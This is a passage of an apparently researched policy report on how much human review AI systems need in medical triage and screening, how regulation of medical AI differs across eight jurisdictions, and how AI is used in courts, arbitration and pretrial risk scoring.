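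NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use, permits the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests hospitals begin with a second reading by a clinician and drop it once they are confident in how the system works locally, a staged approach somewhat like Utah's. The company says updated guidance in December 2025 recommends this move to autonomous use (Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*). Patients with black or brown skin must still have a human review, because researchers have tested DERM on too few of them.

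NICE's evidence allows a rough estimate of what a second reading achieves. Its assessors thought human review might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, the AI alone would miss three cancers and review would catch about two of them. If the AI discharged 300 patients, as NHS England's estimate of 30% implies, reviewing them at the company's price of £17 each would cost £5,100. The extra appointments could cost more than the reviews. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40–50% of the AI's proposed discharges. At that rate, 120 to 150 of the 300 patients would stay on the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. By the previous section's measures, these reviewers have a very high *f*, but a needless appointment does far less harm than a missed melanoma.

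Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at an NHS trust in North West England, starting in November 2024. Among the lesions that had not gone straight to a clinic, dermatologists reviewed images of 311 for which the AI had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and sent 80 for an in-person examination. Four lesions that the AI had classified as benign turned out to be cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

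Three of those four were basal cell carcinomas, which usually grow slowly and rarely spread, but the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. The true number may be higher, because nobody biopsied the 231 discharged lesions. The reviewers called in about 20 people for each cancer they caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the dermatologists would have done with those appointments.

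In this study, DERM detected 95.3% of the cancers among lesions with a biopsy result, while the dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis was cancer for 88.5% of them. The comparison makes the dermatologists look worse than they were, because they had been suspicious enough to arrange the biopsies. The AI had labeled three more cancers, including a melanoma, as probable actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth. Those patients went to a clinic anyway, but at a trust that gave such growths low priority, they might have waited much longer, even with the same AI and threshold.

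### Letting the AI set how many radiologists look

Breast-screening programs in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a design in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan, but never clears a scan on its own. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's output to help them decide. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

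Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. The others were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

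Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers with the AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.0). These rates and the sensitivity figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.8 without it. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared years later, and others might never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up would show how much earlier detection helped these women.

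In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first CE mark for an AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each remaining scan. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the system. The Swedish trial didn't test autonomous reporting either, because a radiologist read every scan. Programs across Europe can now buy the autonomous version, but Vara says its introduction will depend on each country's guidelines.

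### Why these tests suit an AI, and how they go wrong

All these systems answer a narrow question about a standard kind of image, such as whether a mammogram is clearly normal. Later events or further tests can often show whether the answer was right. Patients with a positive result also get a confirmatory test, such as a biopsy or a sputum test, before treatment, so a false alarm rarely leads straight to serious harm. A patient whom the AI wrongly clears gets no such check, so hospitals set thresholds at which the AI refers many healthy people.

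A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, counting cancers that appeared over 39 months. But when researchers ran the AI on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. The sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis software at a fixed score also vary between countries, so WHO asks programs to calibrate the threshold locally.

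Performance can also drift after a successful start, as hospitals buy new scanners or their patients change. A software update can change it immediately. In a Norwegian study, an older version of a mammography AI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, that update would halve the share of these cancers for which only one radiologist reads the mammogram. Another update could lower the scores instead.

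Radiologists can't notice such a change if they never see the cleared films. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these films, which would also keep them used to what a normal film looks like. In the worked example, a tenth of the cleared films would be 123, with about three abnormal ones among them. If the AI began to miss twice as much disease, the sample would contain about six, but that difference could easily be chance, so the hospital would have to read a larger share or combine many months of results. MedTech Dive reports that Vara's monitoring system instead tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and can return a site to full radiologist reading if the values go outside set limits. This can raise an alarm sooner, but it can't show whether a particular woman's cleared scan contained a cancer.

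The AI can't assess every lesion. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, 208 of the 1,230 lesions needed human review because the AI couldn't analyze the photograph. NICE reports that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway aren't eligible for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palm of the hand. Accuracy figures often leave out the images the AI couldn't read, so a buyer should ask what share of all patients it can decide for.

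Referral fails if nobody can take the referred cases. Suppose a tuberculosis program screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have the disease, and its laboratory can run 50 tests. With a strict threshold, the AI flags 50 people, including seven of the ten, and the laboratory finds all seven. With a more sensitive threshold, it flags 250 people, including nine of the ten. If the laboratory tests the first 50 to arrive, it will find about two. Testing the people with the highest scores first would again find seven, but the laboratory would need more capacity to find the other two.

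## How medical oversight rules differ between countries with many and few doctors

A hospital can't let even a well-tested AI clear cases alone if the law requires a human to sign every result, as UK radiation rules do for X-rays. Across eight jurisdictions, such laws are not consistently looser where doctors are scarce, even though a country with one doctor for every 10,000 people can hardly require a doctor to approve everything an AI does. India has about a sixth as many doctors per person as the European Union, yet it forbids AI from prescribing in telemedicine, while the EU has no general rule that a human must approve a medical AI's output.

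### The European Union: someone must be able to step in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest conditions on "high-risk" systems. These include any AI that is itself a medical device and that an outside inspection body has to assess before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* estimates that this covers the vast majority of medical AI. The exceptions are mostly simple devices that their makers certify themselves. MDCG (2025), a group of member-state representatives, adds to these exceptions devices that a hospital builds for its own use under an exemption in device law. A hospital that wrote its own diagnostic software could therefore avoid oversight rules that would bind a company selling the same program.

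The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that make these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. How much of each is required depends on the system's risks, setting and autonomy.

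Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve each medical result. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it does require at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require human approval and did so only there. On this reading, which no court has tested yet, a hospital could let software sign off normal chest X-rays as long as a radiologist monitored the system and could reverse any report.

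Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, which in medicine is usually the hospital. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains that the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also control the data that goes into the system and report incidents. The German Medical Association (2026) takes a stricter view than the Act's wording supports, arguing that doctors are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate oversight of it, least of all to an AI.

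Letting a human intervene isn't always safer. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose software should not let a human interrupt a critical step if stopping would put the patient at risk.

The AI Act applies on top of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires makers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended. According to Hogan Lovells, the older regulation doesn't require human oversight. It also has no concept of a deployer, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to assign anyone to monitor the AI.

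The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the Act's human oversight rule doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices or the hospitals that use them.

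Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 for longer. According to the law's preamble, a model that is lawfully on sale before the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its maker significantly changes the design. A mammography AI certified in 2026 could therefore remain exempt well after August 2028. Companies update AI often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on how big a change regulators regard as significant.

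The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so features that only add convenience or efficiency no longer fall into the high-risk category. This makes little difference to diagnostic software, which usually counts as a device in its own right. The Commission may now also lift particular AI Act duties where device law gives equal protection. It would struggle to justify lifting the human oversight duty while device law has no equivalent.

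That could change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act and regulating their AI through device law instead. Parliament wanted something similar in the Omnibus, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The association now plans to continue the argument in the revision of device law. Under its draft, the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for devices. The German Medical Association wants the Commission to be required to include them, with no gap between the old rules and the new ones.

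### The United States: review by a clinician or review by the FDA

US federal law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check its advice, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve an AI's output. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

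A program that advises a doctor against renewing a blood-pressure prescription, and shows her the kidney results behind the advice, could meet all four criteria for exemption from FDA device regulation. If the same program sent renewals straight to the pharmacy, it would fail, because it would no longer be advising anyone. Software that reads X-rays fails whether or not a radiologist checks its readings. If software fails, the FDA may regulate it as a device, but can still authorize it to work without a human reviewer, as it did with the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

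For software that doesn't read images or signals, a clinician's review can therefore take the place of the FDA's. But the exemption depends on whether the software is meant to make that review possible, so a company doesn't have to show that clinicians actually read the explanation, or what share of the AI's errors they correct. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this share can be low.

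The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics thought the 2022 version imposed limits that the statute did not require. Under that version, software that recommended a single option was more likely to count as a device, so developers added alternatives that made no clinical sense. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided a clinician can review the basis for it.

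Lazarus (2026), in *FDA loosens AI oversight*, welcomes the end of the padded lists but doubts that busy doctors will click through layers of explanation when the answer looks reasonable. He also points out that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers decide when a single answer is justified. The treatment of urgent decisions is also unclear. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice.

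The FDA's guidance isn't binding. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that it never specifically mentions AI, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. It also settles little about chatbots that advise patients directly, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

Some US states reserve certain tasks for licensed doctors and therapists. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that an AI drafts. A Nevada law from the same year forbids companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient about the AI.

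U.S. federal law is an obstacle to AI prescribing because it requires a licensed practitioner. A bill before Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, would count an AI as a practitioner if the state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. By July 2026 the bill had not moved past a House committee, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Utah's pilot for AI prescription renewals relies on a state exemption instead.

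### The other six countries

The UK has no single rule for medical AI. The radiation regulations are law, but the NICE guidance that lets DERM discharge some patients without a dermatologist's review is not. A British patient may therefore need a human to review a normal chest X-ray but not a mole. This difference stems more from the history of radiation safety than from the relative risk of the two decisions.

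In 2022 China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for online care that forbid AI to replace a doctor in diagnosing or treating patients. The treating doctor must write the prescription personally, and the rules ban prescriptions that an AI generates automatically. A ban in Hunan province that made news in early 2025 largely repeated this national rule. In ordinary hospitals, older regulations already allow only registered doctors to prescribe. These rules don't stop doctors from taking an AI's advice, and a Chinese government plan from late 2025 aims to have AI assistance in almost all primary care by 2030.

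India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines (2020) set a similar limit. AI may help a registered doctor assess a patient, but it may not counsel patients or prescribe for them, and the doctor must give the final advice or prescription directly. Despite their name, the guidelines bind doctors because they are part of the profession's code of conduct. A medical council has less power over a software company than over a doctor, whom it can strike off the register.

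Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have national AI strategies or policies, but these set goals and don't bind clinics. All three also have data-protection laws that limit some fully automated decisions, but these laws don't specifically require a clinician to approve a medical AI's output. General laws on medical devices and professional licensing still apply, and a regulator could interpret them as forbidding an AI to practice medicine.

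### Do countries with fewer doctors ask for less review?

The table orders the eight jurisdictions by physician density. The densities are rounded OECD and WHO figures from roughly 2019 to 2022. Countries count doctors differently. China's own figure, for example, is above 3 because it includes assistant doctors.

| Jurisdiction | Doctors per 1,000 people | Must a human approve a medical AI's output? | Main legal source | Binding? |
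|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 4.2 | No general rule, but a human must be able to oversee and override | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for devices from August 2028 |
| UK | 3.2 | Yes for X-ray reports, not for all skin checks | Medical radiation regulations | Yes |
| US | 2.7 | No federal rule, but some states require it for certain tasks | 2016 federal law, state laws | Yes, but FDA guidance is not |
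| China | 2.5 | Yes for online diagnosis and prescriptions | Online care rules (2022) | Yes |
| India | 0.7 | Yes for counseling and prescriptions in telemedicine | Telemedicine guidelines (2020) | Yes, on doctors |
| Nigeria | 0.4 | No specific rule identified | National AI strategy | No |
| Kenya | 0.2 | No specific rule identified | National AI strategy | No |
| Rwanda | 0.1 | No specific rule identified | National AI policy | No |

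The three countries in the last rows of the table have the fewest doctors and no rules. If having no rule counts as requiring less review, the guess that countries with fewer doctors require less review looks right. Among the five jurisdictions with rules, it looks wrong, because China and India have the fewest doctors of the five and the broadest bans on AI acting alone.

Neither pattern is strong evidence. If strictness were unrelated to the supply of doctors, the two countries with the fewest doctors would still be the two strictest of the five one time in ten. The three countries without a rule would have the fewest doctors of the eight by chance only one time in 56, which is more striking. But they are also the poorest of the eight, and a government with a small budget may not yet have written rules for medical AI, whatever it thinks about human review. These eight jurisdictions were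 also chosen because they are large or well studied, and their rules cover different tasks. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of doctor shortages from the effects of wealth, legal tradition and the strength of the medical profession.

American states differ less in wealth and law than countries do, so they provide a small test of how a shortage of doctors affects oversight. Utah and Nevada are neighbors, and both have fewer doctors per person than the national average. Utah let an AI renew prescriptions, while Nevada forbade AI to provide mental health care. These are different tasks, so the two states may not disagree, but a shortage of doctors doesn't lead every legislature to require less review.

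Three different situations can look like freedom to use AI without a doctor, and a regulator who wants to learn from another country should find out which one applies there. In one, a permissive rule, an authority has examined the AI and agreed that it can act alone. An example is the FDA's authorization of IDx-DR, which is based on a trial and specifies what the system may be used for. The agency can withdraw the authorization.

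Where there is no rule, a company can start work in a clinic without showing how often its AI is wrong, and a cautious clinic may refuse a good system because it can't tell whether the law allows it. Brown and Yamoah found that patients in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana had no formal way to have a human check an AI's result. This probably reflects an absence of rules more than a decision that patients didn't need one.

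A strict rule that nobody enforces is the hardest of the three to recognize from outside the country. India reserves prescribing for registered doctors, yet pharmacies there commonly sell antibiotics without a prescription, and many rural patients see practitioners with no medical degree, so a ban on AI prescribing may change little there. Hunan may have repeated China's national ban because some online services were ignoring it, though a regulator may also repeat a rule that most people obey. Counts of inspections and penalties would be better evidence of enforcement than the wording of the law.

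Copying a foreign rule is also risky. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee and Choi, 2026) compares how the US and the EU handle AI that changes after release. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new application for each one. The EU relies more on assessment before sale. The American approach depends on good local data and continuous monitoring, and Lee and Choi expect it to work best in well-resourced settings. A country that allowed pre-approved updates without the monitoring would take a larger risk than the United States does.

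### What a duty of review means where there is no reviewer

WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health puts human autonomy first among its principles. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) summarizes this principle as requiring that clinicians remain able to exercise independent judgment and that "the final decision should remain with humans". Taken literally, that rules out autonomous decisions. But the guidance also allows oversight to vary with the risk, as long as it is meaningful, and counts choosing whether to use an AI for a particular decision as part of that oversight. A ministry could argue that it satisfies the principle by deciding in advance which drugs an AI may renew. WHO's recommendation of X-ray software for tuberculosis screening fits the principle more easily, because a laboratory test still comes before treatment. The guidance isn't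 binding, so each country must decide for itself.

Requiring doctors to review AI consultations takes up a far larger share of their time where doctors are scarce. Suppose a district has 100,000 people who each consult an AI twice a year, and a doctor must spend three minutes reviewing each case. If doctors work 250 days a year, the district's doctors must together spend 40 hours on reviews each working day.

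| Doctors per 1,000 people | Doctors in the district | Cases per doctor per day | Review time per doctor per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (EU) | 420 | 2 | 6 minutes |
| 0.7 (India) | 70 | 11 | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 (Rwanda) | 10 | 80 | 4 hours |

Reviewing every case would take little of a doctor's time at the EU's density of doctors, but at Rwanda's it would take four hours a day, half of each doctor's working time, away from patients whom only a doctor can treat. The burden would be even greater in rural districts, because doctors tend to live in cities. Reviewing a random tenth of the cases instead would cut the four hours to 24 minutes.

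If the district enforces the duty and can't spare the four hours, some patients will get no service. Patients in poorer countries may then turn to a drug seller, who has no duty of review. Patients in rich places can lose services too. After Illinois passed its law, some therapy apps blocked users in the state. The law's supporters may be right that no therapy is better than bad therapy, but that depends on how good the apps are and whether those users can find a human therapist. Britain requires a human to sign off on X-rays, which leaves them in a queue that software might shorten.

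The district could instead keep the service running and let the review become nominal. A doctor with 80 extra cases a day can approve them all in under a quarter of an hour if she spends ten seconds on each. She would satisfy a law that requires only her signature. She might also satisfy the American exemption, which depends on what the software enables her to do, not on how long she spends doing it. The patient gets the AI's decision with a doctor's name on it, and the doctor may get the blame for any mistake. If the service were openly autonomous, the ministry could at least see that other safeguards were needed.

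Another option is to let someone with less training do the review. Kenyan law already licenses clinical officers to diagnose and treat patients, so a Kenyan rule requiring review by "a clinician" would not necessarily require a doctor. The FDA's definition of a health professional also includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists. Allowing these workers to do the review makes the duty much easier to meet, but it doesn't make the review effective. In the Nigerian study, community health workers followed good suggestions from the AI only slightly more often than chance would predict. They may be better at supplying information the AI lacks, such as that a child is limp or that a patient hasn't understood the instructions. Regulators could ask them to check the facts the AI was given and to refer anyone who looks seriously ill, which is more realistic than asking them to judge whether the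 AI chose the right drug.

A doctor can also review cases remotely. India's telemedicine guidelines allow a health worker who is with the patient to consult a registered doctor by video, phone or text. The worker can examine the patient and the doctor can make the decision, so a village without a doctor can still comply with the ban on AI prescribing. At India's density, 34 minutes a day per doctor is burdensome but feasible if the connection works and someone pays for the time. Telemedicine spreads a country's doctors more evenly but doesn't add any, so the average in Rwanda would still be four hours a day. Doctors abroad could take some of the cases, but Rwanda would have to decide whether to recognize their licenses, and they might not know the local diseases or speak Kinyarwanda.

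## Court decisions and arbitration

A legal decision can be invalid because of how someone reached it, even if the result is right, whereas an accurate X-ray report is just as useful to the patient whoever wrote it. In the Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home operator sought about $1.2 million from a public health body. An arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose, had dismissed the claim as too late. The court found nothing in that result that broke Quebec's fundamental legal rules. It annulled the decision anyway, because the legal authorities the arbitrator relied on did not exist, and it concluded that he had handed his reasoning to an AI. A new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a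 state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

The court cared about the method partly because the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his judgment. It also quoted earlier Canadian rulings that treat writing reasons as part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify her first impression sometimes finds that she can't.

Courts depend on procedure because there is often no way to test later whether a decision was right. No test can show whether a landlord was right to call a carpet stain more than "fair wear and tear", in the way a biopsy can show that an AI missed a cancer. An appeal court may disagree with the first judge, but its ruling is also an opinion, though one with more authority. Some legal questions have checkable answers, such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline, and those are the easiest to give to a machine.

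A final judgment is also the last chance to correct an error. Sir Geoffrey Vos makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a speech he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales. The government may use AI to set someone's pension, he says, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the amount.

### Two English judges on where to draw the line

Vos nevertheless thinks it inevitable that machines will decide many routine cases, because they will be much faster and cheaper than judges. He sees compensation for personal injury as one candidate, as does a group of French legal scholars. An AI with access to every recent award could work out a figure for a broken wrist much as a judge does now. He would keep humans to hear final appeals about basic rights, develop the law, and help people understand and accept a machine's decisions.

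Before that happens, he wants a careful public debate, legislation, and fully informed consent from the people who give up a human decision. *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he repeated the warning about consent in Sydney in August.

In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, calls replacing judges with AI a "democratic question" that the public must settle because it uses the courts and pays for them. He guesses that taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would still want a human if they might lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He expects the line between these kinds of cases to move over time.

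It is only a guess he formed in discussions ten years ago, but the distinction is useful because it depends on what a person could lose rather than on the sum in dispute. A claim for £900 of unpaid rent is small, but it belongs with the weighty cases if losing it leads to eviction, so a court service that sorted claims by value alone would misclassify it.

The public's preference can't settle everything, though. Most taxpayers rarely go to court, and they may accept a cheap machine for other people's cases. Vos describes the rule of law as protecting citizens against abuse of power by the state, and the state is often a party in court. A government that chose and paid for the machine that judged its own conduct would have a conflict of interest, even if voters approved.

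### What other countries allow

The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which the Quebec Superior Court quoted, say no judge may delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in 2022, and in 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. None of these rules stops a judge from using AI for help, and AI already informs judges extensively in China, Brazil and Argentina, according to Vos.

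Brazil regulates judges' use of AI in some detail. It has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, according to a study Briggs cites. Judges who want to use AI must take training. They should prefer tools the courts provide, and if they use a private one, they are personally responsible for the result. They can choose whether to mention AI in the judgment, but the court's own system must record every use. A court service needs such a record to compare decisions made with and without AI.

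A California law signed on 30 September requires attorneys to disclose generative AI use in any document they submit to a court, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). An earlier draft would also have required judges to disclose their own use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The final law only tells the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard, which says judges should "consider" disclosure. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk for judges, and at least nine other states have pilots.

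The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court research or interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar tools used in arbitration are also high-risk. From December 2027, Article 14 will require human oversight of all these systems. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain human, but a preamble isn't legally binding by itself. Vos expects pressure to amend these rules.

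### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it, or the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. The table follows the process described in the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* and Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026).

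| Stage | The AI | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest | Parties review it and submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities |
| Submissions | Summarizes the claims, exhibits and law | Parties correct the summaries |
| Case summary | Sets out each side's position, the issues and a timeline | Parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
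| Analysis | Summarizes and analyzes the key issues | Arbitrator edits and gives the AI feedback |
| Award | Drafts the decision | Arbitrator revises and issues it |

The AI learned from more than 1,500 past awards to predict how a human would have ruled. Its accuracy therefore measures how closely it matches earlier arbitrators, including any habits they shared.

There is very little evidence of how the AAA's AI arbitrator performs. The AAA's chief executive said in January 2026 that it had been flooded with requests, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award by March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a builder who owes money may not want a quick ruling. The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot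 Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA also said that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a cut of 40–50%. Both claims were public by the spring, so they can reflect few completed cases, if any. The AAA gives no figure for how often arbitrators change the AI's draft.

Whether the arbitrator's signature is a real check depends on the review that comes before it. This arbitrator does more than a doctor who approves a queue of renewals, because she edits the issues before she sees a draft. The parties also catch errors about their own claims, and nobody has a stronger motive to look for them. But they see neither the AI's legal analysis nor its draft award, where a bad argument or an invented precedent would appear. Showing both sides the draft would take some time and encourage them to reargue the case, but it would also let the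 losing party's lawyer examine the analysis.

An arbitrator who reads a fluent AI draft has already been working within the AI's account of the dispute for some time, so automation bias is a danger. She also doesn't test whether her view holds up when she writes it down, a test the Canadian rulings value. Gorer worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of an algorithm's work, and Briggs asks the same about judges, who might lose the skill of deciding. In Legal Futures' *Vos*, Vos predicts that a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them because of time and cost. He still sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties choosing AI arbitration.

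If an American arbitrator misses a mistake, a court will probably not correct it. Federal law lets judges overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but generally not for poor reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts one invented citation would be enough. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it is still unsettled whether such use would justify overturning an award.

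California's new law also bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI. The Daily Journal predicted that an earlier, longer draft would make the AAA's tool virtually unusable in the state, and the AAA opposed the bill. The final version dropped several prohibitions, including one on using AI to replace an arbitrator's independent analysis, but kept the one on delegation. An AI that analyzes the issues and drafts the award seems to do part of the deciding, though the AAA can reply that only the human decides. Horton thinks federal arbitration law might override an outright state ban.

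The AAA could settle much of the argument about signatures with an experiment. In a random sample of cases, one arbitrator would write a provisional decision before seeing the AI's analysis, and a second would review the AI's draft in the usual way. If the reviewers agreed with the AI far more often than the first arbitrators did, the draft would be influencing their decisions.

### What judges do with risk scores

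American judges were using statistical advice long before language models. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, she may see a score based on his age, past convictions and missed court dates. Some states also give judges a similar score at sentencing. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed this in 2016, as long as the score does not determine the sentence.

The best argument for following such predictions comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They estimated that using an algorithm to decide whom to jail could reduce failures among released defendants, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures. The researchers inferred how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the behavior of similar defendants whom more lenient judges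 had released. Their estimates assume that the algorithm's choices take effect, but real judges can ignore them.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found that judges changed the bail they set but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The scores had no effect on the racial gap in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. Alex Albright studied the same reform and found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score.

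Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia sentencing. Defendants with high risk scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Those overrides were mistakes by the score's standard, but the judges may have been applying the law correctly, because courts have long considered the young less to blame and treated youth as a reason for mercy. An agency that counted every override as an error could therefore count correct decisions as mistakes.

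Bail decisions are closer to pure forecasts, and judges' overrides look worse in these cases. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. A court could use such results to decide which judges' overrides to trust, although singling them out would threaten their independence.

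By contrast, in a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues showed a judge a risk score in some cases but not in others. The score did not clearly improve decisions about cash bail, and following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The two studies used different scores in different courts, so one algorithm may simply have been better, and a court can't assume that its own score is as good as the better one.

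Even a score that predicts reoffending accurately can treat racial groups differently. Suppose people with a high score reoffend 60% of the time and people with a low score 20%, whatever their race. If half of one group and a quarter of another have high scores, then among people who would not reoffend, a third of the first group get a high score but only a seventh of the second. If courts jail people for high scores, people in the first group who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be jailed as those in the second. While the groups' reoffending rates differ, no adjustment can make scores equally accurate for both groups and also equalize the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, unless the forecast is perfect. Those reoffending rates are usually based on arrests, which also depend on where the police look. Choosing between the two kinds of fairness is a legal and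 political decision that a software supplier shouldn't make.

### Giving judges' cases to a language model

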